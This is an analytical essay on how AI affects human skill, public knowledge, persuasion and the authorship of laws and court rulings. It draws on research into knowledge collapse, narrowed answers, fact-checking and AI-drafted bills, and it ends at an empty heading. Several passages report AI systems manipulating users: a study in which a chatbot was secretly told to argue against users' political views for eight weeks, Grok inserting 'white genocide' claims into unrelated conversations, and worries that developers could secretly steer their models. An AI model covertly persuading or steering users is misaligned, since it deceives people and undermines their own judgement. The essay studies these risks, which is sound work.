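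A calculator leaves people to decide what to calculate. An engineer using one still has to know that a bridge's load matters. A chatbot will choose the method, do the sums and explain the result, so a user may finish the task without deciding what to calculate.

Aircraft autopilots are a closer match to AI because they also take over a long chain of decisions and sometimes hand it back with little warning. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested sixteen airline pilots in a simulator with the automation switched off. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft fairly well, but they had more trouble keeping track of where they were and working out what to do next. If AI has a similar effect, people who rely on it may keep the routine skills of a job but lose the judgement needed to combine them.

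In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to have their pilots fly by hand more often when conditions allowed it. Hospitals could similarly do some examinations without AI and record how many adenomas each doctor finds, though patients in those examinations would lose the AI's help. The Polish clinics were already scheduling days without AI as part of a trial, and nobody could have measured the fall without those days.

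## What happens when AI stands between people and public knowledge?

Nearly everything a person knows about inflation, vaccines or a distant war comes from other people, so citizens can't maintain this knowledge on their own the way a doctor can keep up her skill by doing some examinations without AI. People used to put it together from newspapers, neighbours, books and search results, which often disagreed. Now they can ask a chatbot and get a single answer that combines what many people wrote.

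Those answers also end up back in the sources. In an example from *RAG Collapse* (2026), a journalist writing about the best film of all time asks ChatGPT for a list and then writes the article herself. Software that detects AI text wouldn't flag the article, but ChatGPT chose the films, and another AI system may later draw on what she wrote. Writers who all relied on Google's top results created a similar loop before AI, though each article took more work.

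### A loop between people and AI

Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, built a mathematical model of such a loop. It starts from a standard description of how people learn from one another, which the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed in 1974. In each round, everyone replaces their belief with a weighted average of their own belief and other people's:

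pᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ pⱼ(t).

Here pⱼ(t) is person j's belief in round t, and Tᵢⱼ is the weight that person i gives it. Each person's weights add up to 1.

An AI system then publishes a summary, a(t), which it updates from what people currently believe:

a(t+1) = ρ·a(t) + (1 − ρ)·Σᵢ αᵢ pᵢ(t).

The training weight αᵢ is how much person i's belief counts in the AI's data, and ρ is how much of its previous answer the system keeps. A low ρ means fast updating. People mix the summary with what they hear from one another:

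pᵢ(t+1) = (1 − βᵢ)·Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ pⱼ(t) + βᵢ·a(t),

where βᵢ is how heavily person i relies on AI.

In the model, everyone starts with one unbiased, equally reliable estimate and gets no new evidence later. The best possible shared belief is therefore the simple average of these estimates. Beliefs always converge on a single value, and the further that value is from the average, the worse the community has learned.

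Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo want to know how many homes a flood damaged. Ana and Ben each estimate 100, and Cleo, who lives across the river, estimates 400. The best shared estimate is the average, 200. Ana and Ben mostly talk to each other, so when they revise their estimates, each gives 45% of the weight to Ana's figure, 45% to Ben's and 10% to Cleo's. Cleo gives 70% to her own and 15% to each of theirs. After one round of revisions, Ana and Ben say 130 and Cleo says 310. Eventually they all settle on 175, which is too low because Ana and Ben keep repeating each other, so Cleo's information counts for a quarter instead of a third.

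If we add an AI system that gives all three people equal weight, its first answer is 200, which is exactly right. What happens next depends on how fast the system updates and who relies on it. The numbers are invented, but the results follow from the model's equations.

| Who relies on AI | Final estimate, fast updating (ρ = 0.1) | Final estimate, slow updating (ρ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 175 | 175 |
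| All three (β = 0.5 each) | 191 | 198 |
| Mostly Cleo (β = 0.9, others 0.1) | 168 | 188 |
| Mostly Ana and Ben (β = 0.9 each, Cleo 0.1) | 210 | 203 |

AI usually helps here, but when Cleo is the heavy user and the system updates quickly, the group does worse than it would without AI. Cleo has replaced her own figure with the AI's, so nobody keeps repeating what she saw across the river, while Ana and Ben keep repeating what they saw. The system's second answer is 191 and its third is 173, because it is now averaging estimates that have already moved towards Ana and Ben's. A slow system's answer stays closer to its early one, and its third answer is still 196.

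Acemoglu and colleagues prove a general version of this for a population with a majority group and a minority group. They call a gain robust if AI is better than no AI for every pattern of reliance, and for every degree of separation between the groups within a chosen range. Robustness matters because a developer can't know exactly who talks to whom or who will trust the answers. If the system updates faster than a certain threshold, essentially no choice of training weights gives a robust gain, but a range of weights does if it updates more slowly. The proof assumes that people are several times as likely to have links inside their own group as outside it.

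A slow system preserves whatever mix of views it started with, good or bad, so slow updating is not good in itself. Suppose Cleo rarely posts online, so the AI system gives her figure only 10% of the weight, and all three people rely on it equally. The group then ends up at 147 with fast updating and 134 with slow updating, both worse than having no AI. The model also leaves out the main drawback of slow updating, because no new evidence ever arrives. In a real flood, the count of damaged homes would change every day, and a slow system would lag behind it.

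A developer can't simply give the minority extra weight either. Acemoglu and colleagues find that when people rely on AI only lightly, extra weight helps only if the groups are moderately separated. It overcorrects if the groups mix freely, and if they hardly talk, the majority's information no longer limits the minority's errors.

Users can help counter the loop by learning for themselves when an answer copied from AI fails. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a simulation by Collins and others in which an AI system tracks the population's average belief and people can copy it with little effort. Copying left the population no better off overall unless people responded to failed answers in this way.

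### One system for everything, or several

Acemoglu and colleagues also compare a single global AI system with local ones that each cover one topic. For example, a fishing town and a farming town might face one question about fish stocks and another about soil, with each town having first-hand knowledge of only its own subject. Each local system covers one question and learns from the town that knows that subject. Both towns can use both systems, although each relies more on its own. In the model, these local systems always improve learning on both questions compared with having no AI.

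If a single global system replaces the local ones, learning gets worse on at least one question. The global system uses the same training weights for everything, so each town's share of influence is the same on both questions. If the fishers have 70% of the influence over beliefs about fish, they also have 70% over beliefs about soil, and the farmers have 30%. Raising the farmers' share would improve learning about soil but worsen learning about fish.

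This is a good argument against giving everyone's views the same weight on every subject, but a weaker one against large AI models. One model can draw on fishery reports for one question and soil surveys for the other, which the theorem's assumptions exclude. The local systems also have a large built-in advantage because their designers already knew which town was well informed. Identifying the well-informed group is often easy with fish and soil, but much harder with a disputed question such as why a city's crime rate has risen, where several groups believe they are the ones with first-hand knowledge.

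### When the obvious answer is the cheapest

An AI system can narrow what people know without distorting any estimate. The Decoder reports an example from Andrew Peterson, who studies this narrowing. Someone asks what causes inflation, and a model answers "monetary policy". The answer isn't fabricated, but a person who stops there won't learn that energy prices and broken supply chains can also cause inflation.

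In *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, Peterson simulates 25 people who repeatedly choose how to learn. They can draw on the full range of knowledge, pay less for an AI version that covers only the middle of that range, or do neither. What they learn is added to a shared body of public knowledge, and they earn more when they bring it closer to the truth. Unusual knowledge therefore becomes more rewarding as it gets scarcer, which gives people who notice what is missing a reason to return to the full range.

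In the main version, they don't notice fast enough. On a scale from 0 to 1, the public picture ends up 0.09 away from the truth when AI has no price advantage and 0.22 away when it is 20% cheaper. The gap is smaller when people learn quickly that rare knowledge is valuable. The gap also depends on new generations who mistake the narrowed picture they inherit for everything there is to know. Without them, the picture loses some rare knowledge but does not keep shrinking.

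Acemoglu and colleagues modelled a collapse in which people stop making the effort that renews general knowledge. In Peterson's model, people may work as hard as ever, and unusual knowledge is still on record, but hardly anyone looks at it. That problem should be easier to reverse, as long as someone remembers that the knowledge exists.

Peterson assumes that AI leaves out less common knowledge, and his result depends on how much it leaves out. If it omits only very rare knowledge, the effect is minimal. He also ran a small test on two early models, asking each 100 times for a list of twenty languages. They mentioned Italian 508 times and a sign language once, although about 72 million people use sign languages and about 68 million speak Italian. Those models are far weaker than current ones, so the test shows only that such gaps can occur.

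### Which solutions AI mentions

Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026), in *Narrowing the Horizon*, studied which topics AI answers bring up. They asked 29 models for the best or most promising solution to the climate crisis, in 64 wordings and 50 times per wording. They sorted the 92,800 one-sentence answers into 48 topics.

The main comparison was between base models, which have only learned to predict text, and versions that developers had trained further to answer questions helpfully. This further training, called post-training, made renewable energy much more prominent in answers and made social and political approaches and alternative economic systems rarer. The odds that an answer mentioned renewable energy were about 45 times as high in large post-trained models as in small base models. For a topic that appears in 10% of answers, multiplying the odds by 45 would raise its share to about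 83%.

Peter and colleagues found the same kind of shift when they asked about poverty and homelessness. Proposals for retraining workers and universal basic income became more common, while proposals to reform pensions and how landlords operate became less common. The models did not simply avoid radical proposals, since a universal basic income would be a large change in most countries.

The shifts also varied between models. Nuclear energy became less common in answers from the post-trained open models but was much more common in answers from newer commercial ones such as Claude Haiku and GPT-5-Nano. Telling the commercial models to brainstorm before answering restored a little variety. ClimateGPT, a specialised model, stayed closest to the base models. This fits the case for specialised systems, although it is only one model.

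It is hard to say how many of these omissions are a loss. Someone who asks for the best solution in one sentence is asking the model to leave things out. Base models are also a strange standard, because how often they mention an idea doesn't measure its merit. The tests also excluded web search, which many chatbots now use. Comparing models' answers with what people would otherwise read is more useful. Wright and others, cited by Peter and colleagues, found that 27 models produced a significantly narrower set of claims than basic web searches did.

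Peter and colleagues didn't test whether voters who get these answers start to forget the missing options, which is the important question for public debate. Such an effect is plausible, because research on news media has long found that the issues journalists cover most become the ones the public considers important.

### Arguing with a machine

There is much more evidence on whether AI can change people's minds once an issue has come up. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 written conversations. In most, a participant in Britain rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI system trying to change their mind, and then rated it again.

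Talking to AI moved people by about 13 points compared with a chat about something unrelated. Ordinary people moved their partners by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3. After about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, the debaters still reached only 9.7. When people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity, they gave 21 pence more after talking to AI than after an unrelated chat. Talking to a canvasser raised donations by 7 pence over the same baseline.

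AI seems to be more persuasive mainly because it writes more. Its messages averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive, and false claims were associated with about as much persuasion as true ones. Whether people thought their partner had made things up had almost no relation to how many of the claims were inaccurate.

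When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

### Eight weeks of quiet argument

Participants in those experiments had agreed to hear an argument. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion on people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot that could search the web, write code and remember its users, and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each user's opinion of a universal basic income whenever the subject fit naturally. Other participants used the same chatbot without those instructions, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at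 the end.

The secret campaign shifted support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction. That estimate is too uncertain to rule out zero effect, although a more sensitive index of three questions showed a small effect. The single open conversation shifted support by 21 points.

The secret version failed partly because the subject rarely came up. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because it touches on jobs and money, and late in the experiment they added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings, but 40% of the targeted users never encountered the subject. Those who did usually read a sentence or two about it in a conversation about something else, and people with more openings for the argument were no more persuaded. Targeted users were also slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased and slightly less willing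 to keep using it.

A persuader's effect on public opinion depends on how many people they reach and how much each one moves. If 5% of voters each had one open conversation that pushed them in the same direction, a 21-point shift among them would move the whole electorate by about 1 point. If that effect then faded as it did in Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, about 0.15 points would remain months later. Opposing campaigns can both use AI, so some of their efforts would cancel out.

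A company that secretly steered its own chatbot would not face that competition inside the conversation. Its influence would push users in one direction, so it wouldn't cancel out when their votes were counted, and a 1-point shift can decide a close election. But the experiment suggests that to have a larger effect, the company would have to argue more openly, which would make it easier to catch. Outsiders can send a chatbot the same questions every week and look for changes. In May 2025, people noticed without an audit that Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, was bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball.

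Neither experiment tested the gradual influence that Peter and colleagues worry about. Velez and colleagues measured whether a chatbot could change people's opinion of one policy, but not whether years of answers that mention basic income and omit landlord reform would change which policies people have opinions about.

### Correcting mistakes in public

The ability to deliver many relevant facts quickly also makes AI good at correcting false beliefs. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. A believer often has a long list of specific claims, and few friends or relatives could answer each one from memory.

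AI can also answer far more questions than human fact-checkers can. X users often reply to a post by asking Grok whether it is true, and usually get a public answer within seconds. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, collected 47,899 such requests from January and February 2026. They compared Grok's answers with Community Notes, which are corrections written by volunteers that X displays if other volunteers rate them as helpful. Only 968 (3.3%) of the 29,294 posts they could compare displayed a note, but they found 30,390 answers from Grok about the same posts.

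Grok can also confirm that a post is true. When it gave a clear verdict, it judged 51% of the posts to be true. X doesn't display Community Notes that confirm a post, even though volunteers had written almost 3,000 of them for posts in the sample. People who wrongly doubt something true are as misinformed as people who believe something false, and an assistant can help them by confirming that it is true.

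Grok's accuracy is harder to judge, because fact-checkers often disagree. Wack and Warren describe a study by Renault and others in which three professionals rated 188 posts. An earlier version of Grok agreed with a professional 58% of the time, and the professionals agreed with one another 59% of the time. That is impressive for a free service, but the professionals' disagreement also means that many of these questions have no simple answer.

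Readers often can't check Grok's verdicts, because only 30% of its answers named a source or gave a link. Another 60% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest offered no evidence. A Community Note normally includes links and has to satisfy a range of volunteers, whereas everyone who asks Grok about a widely shared claim may get the same mistake. A second opinion would help. Wack and Warren gave a sample of the same posts to Perplexity, another AI system. Excluding posts it couldn't resolve, Perplexity agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. People could start by checking the posts on which the two systems disagree.

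People don't yet all consult the same AI system, either. Renault and others found that people who asked Grok for fact-checks leaned Republican, while those who asked Perplexity leaned Democratic. This reduces the risk that everyone will share the same error, but each party could end up with its own errors. *Asking Grok* (2026) examined 169,137 exchanges on X, and Wack and Warren, citing that study, report that the answers often reach only small audiences. For now, Grok mostly helps the person who asked and a few others reading the thread.

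AI can also give people access to more information. A reader can use a chatbot's translations to follow a debate in a country whose newspapers she couldn't otherwise read. She may then encounter more points of view than she did before AI, even if each answer she gets is narrower than a page of search results.

### Is a reliable source enough?

Even if AI answers become more accurate than what most people would find for themselves, whether people understand those answers is a separate question. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, distinguishes two ways a belief can be justified. A commuter is justified in believing that a bridge will hold because engineers are reliable, while an engineer is justified because she can explain why it will hold. Hila calls the engineer's kind of knowledge reflective.

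Nobody has time for reflective knowledge of more than a few subjects, so Hila accepts that people must take most things on trust. For this to work, they must understand the reasons and apply the highest standards in their own field, and keep asking whether their sources in every other field still deserve trust. Hila fears that reliable AI will weaken both habits, because experts would have less reason to work through problems themselves and other people would have less reason to ask who checked the results.

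The AI proofs of 2026 went well beyond what people had already reasoned through, so Hila's claim that language models only transmit such reasoning is out of date. But those proofs make the worry about understanding more serious, because people can now rely on results that no one can yet explain. In Hila's account, trust in experts was acceptable because someone ultimately knew the reasons.

Hila also considers a more hopeful possibility. If people rely on AI so much that the stock of reliable knowledge stops growing, reasoning for oneself will become valuable again and more people will do it. This could happen only if people notice the problem. In Peterson's simulation, public knowledge recovered best when people quickly saw the value of what they were missing.

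Before a town votes on a flood barrier, a resident might ask a chatbot about it and learn that it would cut the yearly chance of a serious flood from one in twenty to one in a hundred. She can reasonably trust that figure, as she would a hydrologist's. Requiring every voter to understand river modelling would exclude nearly everyone, and the town would probably decide better with accurate figures than with rumours.

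To decide how to vote, she still has to judge whether the barrier is worth more to the town than a new school, and no source can be reliable about that in the way it can about floods. She also needs to understand some of the reasons behind the figure. If it is based on rainfall staying the same, she needs to know that to tell when the town should reconsider. This is much less than Hila's standard requires of experts, but she couldn't do it with the number alone.

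A reliable answer can also leave out something important. Every sentence about the barrier could be true, and the resident might still never learn that the town could move forty houses to higher ground instead. She might find out by asking follow-up questions, which chatbots make easy, but she would first have to suspect that something was missing. People who talk to neighbours with different interests are more likely to hear about the houses without asking.

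Hila's duty to keep judging one's sources may be the hardest to carry out. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants couldn't tell true claims from false ones during a conversation, so a voter can't judge a chatbot by how convincing it sounds. She needs evidence from outside the conversation, such as published tests of its accuracy, links she can open, or a local newspaper's reporting on the same question, provided the reporter didn't get the figure from the same chatbot. Before an important vote, the town could ask a few people to work out the flood risk without AI and publish their estimate next to the chatbot's. Their estimate might well be less accurate, but if the two differed greatly, residents would know that one of them needed checking.

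## Who is the author of a law or ruling drafted with AI?

Before residents can vote on a flood barrier, someone has to write a proposal specifying how high the wall will be, who pays for it and which houses stay outside it. Legislators and officials now use AI for some of this writing. To identify the author, we have to ask who formed the judgement behind each choice, who can give the reasons for it, and who could have decided otherwise.

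### AI-written text in two parliaments

*Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues, 2026) examined written statements to the UK Parliament, which ministers use to announce decisions, and motions in the Swedish parliament, which are proposals by its members. It did not examine speeches or laws, so the headline of Euronews' article on the research, *Politicians are letting AI write speeches and laws without telling voters* (2026), goes further than the study does.

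Suvanto and colleagues took 1,400 texts in each language from years before chatbots were in common use. AI summarised each text and then wrote a new version from the summary alone. The researchers used the pairs to train a detector that gives every word and two-word phrase a weight, positive if it is more typical of the AI versions and negative if it is more typical of the human ones. For example, "United Kingdom" has a positive weight and "UK" has a negative one. The detector classifies a text as AI-written if its weights add up to zero or more, so no single phrase decides the result.

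On new paragraphs, the detector was right 95% of the time in English and 97% in Swedish. It wrongly flagged 6.2% of the human-written English paragraphs and 4.3% of the Swedish ones. It makes fewer mistakes on whole texts because they contain more evidence. The table's count of flagged paragraphs includes only those the detector flagged with higher confidence.

| Texts | Whole text flagged | At least one paragraph flagged |
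|---|---|---|
| UK, 2021 | 0.1% | 2.4% |
| UK, January to April 2026 | 2.1% | 15.5% |
| Sweden, 2021–22 | 0.03% | 1.0% |
| Sweden, 2025–26 | 6.5% | 9.4% |

ChatGPT did not exist in 2021, so the earlier figures show the detector's false positive rate. Allowing for that, about 13% of recent UK statements and 8% or 9% of recent Swedish motions contain a paragraph written by AI. The jump in UK statements flagged as entirely AI-written is less certain than it looks, because ministers issue only about 800 statements a year, and 2.1% of four months' worth is five or six statements. The Swedish total is larger, at around 300 motions in the last session. *Allt fler motioner skrivs med AI* (Delaryd, 2026) reports no large differences between parties.

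None of the texts disclosed any use of AI. Suvanto and colleagues searched for words such as "chatbot" and "Claude" and read every match.

These figures measure who chose the words, which is only loosely related to authorship. Civil servants were drafting ministers' statements long before AI. A detector may flag a member who formed her own judgement and had a chatbot write out her arguments, but miss one who asked a chatbot what to think and retyped the answer in her own style.

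### Drafts from Washington, the states and Brussels

In the US House of Representatives, lawyers in the nonpartisan Office of Legislative Counsel turn members' ideas into legal text. Congressional staff and outside groups now send them drafts written with Claude or ChatGPT. *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Politico investigation based on interviews with eight current and former officials. In it, a person who had advised the office said that its lawyers spend longer repairing such drafts than they would starting afresh.

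Nobody has published a count of these drafts. Requests to the office rose by 72% between 2023 and 2025, according to Gizmodo, but that figure doesn't separate AI from other causes. More drafts that need expert review are now reaching lawyers with less experience. The office has hired many more lawyers, so their average experience has fallen by 22% since the 2019–20 Congress, and 58% of them have served less than ten years.

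According to Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol*, congressional staff who draft with AI reportedly no longer have to learn an issue as deeply, so they know less about what their own bills are for. This finding matters more for authorship than the workload does.

Use is growing elsewhere too. The Economist (2026) cites a survey in which 44% of staff in US state legislatures used AI for work in 2025, up from 20% a year earlier. At the European Parliament, about 2,100 people, roughly a fifth of the staff, use it every day. Stanciuc (2026), in *European Parliament builds its own AI platform for MEPs*, reports that committee chairs complained in July 2026 of a surge in amendments, some of which cited laws that don't exist. The Parliament responded by building its own platform, EPGenAI Hub, so that members would stop pasting confidential drafts into public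 chatbots. The platform protects the drafts but doesn't show who thought them through.

### One bill from idea to vote

Monique Priestley, a Democrat in Vermont's House of Representatives, used language models to help with research as she developed her State Information Practices Act, according to McQue's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* The bill concerns the data that the state holds about people.

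Priestley appears to have chosen the problem herself. She wanted to protect this data, particularly when the federal government or companies might receive it. She can explain why that matters, and she could have worked on something else.

AI had more influence on her options. She used it to compare how other states protect their data, which led her to a California law. She then asked the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, whether it had been involved in such efforts, and based her bill on California's. She made the choice herself and could check it with other people, but she was choosing from what the model had shown her. If it had left out a better law in Oregon, she would have had little chance of noticing, just as someone who asks for the best climate policy won't notice the ones the answer omits.

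A single word in a bill can settle a large policy question. Wade Ballou, the former head of the House drafting office, gives the example of money that could be a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion or a grant. A $1,000 credit cuts the tax bill of anyone who owes that much by $1,000. A $1,000 deduction lowers taxable income instead, so it saves $370 for someone who pays a top rate of 37% and $120 for someone who pays 12%. If a chatbot writes "deduction" and the aide doesn't know the difference, the bill favours the rich even though nobody decided that it should. Priestley asks AI to suggest revisions to particular provisions and then runs her proposals past another person. That check keeps the judgement human only if the other person asks why a word like "deduction" is there.

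Some wording can be checked against a clear test. Bloomberg Government's *House Conservatives Use 'Byrd Bot' AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan* (2026) reports that in January 2026 a group of conservative House Republicans used a tool nicknamed the "Byrd Bot" on a $1.6 trillion budget plan. The tool generates text that complies with a Senate rule requiring every provision to affect the budget. An expert can check compliance without judging whether the cuts are wise, so a member can delegate the compliance work and still make that judgment.

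At the amendment stage, time becomes the main constraint. Kitson (2026) reports in *European Parliament President Metsola warns against using AI to draft laws* that an AI tool gave one member wrong legal advice and that experts needed two days to demonstrate the error. The tool probably produced the advice in seconds. A committee facing hundreds of amendments can't spend two days on each, so it may accept or reject them without knowing what they would do. Priestley also worries that a lobbyist could give a committee chair AI-written language that no lawyer reviews, though she knows of no case.

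Human legislators still cast the final vote, and a majority can reject the bill. But if most members rely on a colleague from the committee, who relies on her aide, who relies on a chatbot, two hundred members may vote freely on a choice that none of them made.

### What a signature is worth

A judge's signature can become a formality, as has already happened in US courts. In October 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, explained to a Senate committee chairman why they had withdrawn orders that contained serious errors. An intern in one judge's office had used ChatGPT and a clerk in the other's had used Perplexity, and both drafts went out before the usual review. The orders carried the authority of judges who had not properly checked them. Lawyers in the cases spotted the errors, but many administrative decisions lack that safeguard.

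How often people overrule AI is a better sign of real review than their right to do so. The Congressional Research Service, which writes neutral summaries of bills, found that fewer than 3% of 3,000 AI-generated summaries met its accuracy standards, Legis1 reported after a June 2026 hearing. Newer models may do better, but the reviewers were clearly using their own judgement.

At the other extreme, Polish job centres began using an algorithm in 2014 to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital-rights group, found that they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred.

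A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers have stopped thinking. If a system is right 98% of the time, a perfect reviewer approves 980 of 1,000 recommendations, and one who never looks at them approves all 1,000. An agency could tell them apart by adding fifty recommendations it knows are wrong, counting how many each reviewer catches, and removing the ones they miss before they affect anyone.

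Frequent overruling doesn't prove good judgement either. When Kentucky required judges to consider risk scores in bail decisions from 2011, their decisions changed substantially at first. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson found that they gradually returned to their old habits. The judges still made the decisions, but the scores had not led to a lasting improvement.

### The case that AI destroys institutions

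In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2026) make the most sweeping argument about these changes, calling current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions". Their term "institution" refers to the shared norms and expectations that guide a field such as law or medicine, not to a particular court or hospital. They say institutions last because people inside them learn from one another, argue about the rules and slowly change them. They argue that AI damages this process in three ways, even when people use it as its designers intended.

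They write that AI erodes expertise whether it is right or wrong. Officials get less practice and have less to pass on to their successors when it is right, and they have to spend time finding and repairing its mistakes when it is wrong. This dilemma applies to any assistant. A law clerk who does excellent research also leaves the judge with less practice. But the clerk learns from the work and may become a judge, whereas an AI system that replaces her leaves the court with one fewer person in training.

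Hartzog and Silbey also argue that AI can only draw on the past and rarely produces original ideas. The proofs of 2026 have made that claim outdated, at least in mathematics. If institutions need people, it can't be because AI is unable to produce new ideas.

Their second argument, that AI short-circuits decisions, is stronger. They imagine a taxpayer who learns that she owes $100,000 because a new system found unpaid taxes. She objects, and officials tell her that they don't know how it reached the figure but that it makes no calculation errors. Even if the figure is right, she has no reasoning to dispute, and no official has had to consider whether the rule makes sense in her case. A system built by a developer now contains the choices that used to be in a public rule.

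In a similar case in 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let a judge consider a risk score when sentencing Eric Loomis, although the software's maker kept its method secret. The court required that the score not be the deciding factor. Loomis could therefore hear the judge's other reasons, but he couldn't examine how the software had weighed the facts about him.

Institutions also need people who will object or refuse. Hartzog and Silbey recall Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 declined to report an apparent American missile attack that turned out to be a false alarm. An official who objects puts her career at risk, so her superiors can see that she means it. A warning from software puts no one's career at risk, so it is easier to ignore.

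The third argument, that AI isolates people, has the weakest support. Hartzog and Silbey cite a survey about "workslop", AI output that creates more work for whoever receives it. Of those who had received it, 54% saw the sender as less creative and 42% as less trustworthy. These are reactions to bad work, so they don't show how good AI work affects colleagues. In the Habermas Machine experiments, by contrast, groups moved closer together with an AI mediator.

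Hartzog and Silbey treat the damage as inevitable, but the harm in their examples often depends on procedure. They mention reports from employees of the US Food and Drug Administration that Elsa, the agency's AI assistant, invented studies. Those employees still knew enough to catch the errors. Whether employees can still do that in ten years depends on whom the agency hires and what work it gives them.

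### Measuring what officials can do alone

Šucha (2026), in *AI's Real Danger Is What It Does Well*, explains why an agency might not notice the change. He describes a ministry or court as accumulated human judgement, such as knowing which precedent fits an odd case or which line in a budget hides a problem. Most of this judgement is held by people and in their working relationships, and newcomers learn it by doing ordinary work alongside experienced colleagues.

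Ministries adopt AI to save time. In a UK government trial with 20,000 civil servants, an AI assistant saved each of them about 26 minutes a day. Managers then find that fewer people can produce the same output, and they cut junior posts first because AI can most easily match that work. The ministry's output, which is nearly all it measures, stays the same while it loses the skill to check that output, much as a hospital department could when its older doctors retire one by one.

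Šucha considers AI safe for officials to use in screening sources or making forecasts they can soon check against events, but unsafe for drafting the options in a brief to a minister. The wording of those options influences what seems politically possible, and later events won't reveal that one was missing. The Vermont bill fits this concern, since AI influenced it most at that stage.

His main proposal is a dependency index. An institution would regularly test its staff with and without AI and track the gap between the two scores. This is a good idea, but the gap alone could mislead. Suppose officials find 70 of 100 planted errors in draft regulations on their own and 80 with AI, a gap of 10. Three years later the gap is 25. The officials may have lost skill and now find 55 alone and 80 with AI, or the AI may have improved, so that they still find 70 alone but 95 with AI. The institution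 should publish both scores and watch the unassisted one.

It should also test new recruits separately from experienced staff. Planted errors won't measure the judgement that Šucha cares about most, because a list of policy options can't be checked against a correct answer. To assess that judgement, experienced officials could grade briefs without knowing which were written with AI, and question the writers about what they had left out.

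Nobody yet has such scores for a ministry or parliament. The deskilling studies of doctors and students make the worry plausible, but Šucha's account of whole institutions losing their judgement remains a prediction.

### Legislators have always had ghostwriters

One reply is that staff, government lawyers and lobbyists have always written most laws for legislators. Ryan Calo, a law professor, told McQue that much legislation is the work of "20 year old interns" and that AI might improve on some of them. The US Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in the 1990s, and Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* says that lobbyists, companies and outside groups have filled the gap it left. A member who can get a competent first draft from a chatbot may depend less on these groups.

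This could matter most to those with the least help. Priestley points out that legislators in Vermont and many other states have neither offices nor paid staff. Nick Hoheisel, a Republican in the Kansas House, gave The Economist the same reason for using AI. A small party could propose a full alternative budget, a tenants' group could bring its council a draft by-law instead of a complaint, and a poor country with three drafting lawyers could prepare a modern law on data or insolvency without waiting for foreign consultants. In each case, more people would have a say in what the law contains.

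The evidence for this gain is thin so far. Similar rates of use across Swedish parties don't show that small ones benefit more. Drafts are also only useful if someone reads them, and the strain on the House office suggests review is becoming a bottleneck there, as it is at arXiv. Calo fears the same problem in public consultations, where agencies might start to ignore comments because they can't tell which come from people a rule affects.

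Human authorship of an institution requires that people understand enough of each step to correct it, not that one person design the whole. English common law grew out of thousands of rulings with no overall designer, but a judge gave reasons for each ruling, and later judges could limit or reject them. Institutions that nobody designed as a whole can therefore still have human authorship to lose, and a court could lose it while its body of law kept growing.

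Human ghostwriters also did more than supply words. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) describes how Ward Hussey, the House's main tax drafter for much of the postwar period, grilled congressional staff about their policy choices, the consequences and the alternatives before he wrote anything. Staff had to decide whether they wanted a tax credit or a deduction before they could have a bill.

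That practice was fading long before chatbots. In the mid-1990s the House tax committee began to require legislative text before it would consider a proposal, and drafting became more scattered. TaxProf Blog suggests that AI could complete this decline, but could also remedy it if staff use it in a back-and-forth that repeats some of Hussey's questions. A chatbot could put those questions to staff, much as one asked questions in the experiment with car features.

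The larger difference between a model and a ghostwriter is who controls it. Hussey worked for the House, which could replace him. A lobbyist works for a client, and a careful legislator can find out which one. A company controls a commercial model, and legislators may use that model to write laws about the company. Priestley worries that a developer could subtly shift the output in its own favour. When she asked a model about the dangers of AI, she was surprised that it gave her evidence that AI is risky. That is mildly reassuring, but a bias in how a model words an exemption would be much harder to notice.

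The number of legislatures that use the same model also matters. Suppose that fifty states each write a disaster-aid law, and that each state's drafter has a 10% chance of forgetting tribal lands. On average, five states will make the mistake, and they can copy a correct text from one of the other forty-five. If all fifty states use one model, and there is a 10% chance that it makes the mistake in all fifty laws and a 90% chance that it makes it in none, the average is still five. But if the mistake occurs, no other state's law will reveal it. Real legislatures fall between these extremes, because they write different instructions and have lawyers who edit the results.

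States copied one another's laws before AI. When Priestley copied California's, she knew whose law it was and could ask how it had worked there. A legislator who accepts a clause from a chatbot may also be copying, but without knowing from whom. The European Parliament's hub will offer models from four companies, which may help if the models make different mistakes. A simpler protection would be to have one person draft the key definitions before anyone uses a chatbot.

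### If the results are better, why does authorship matter?

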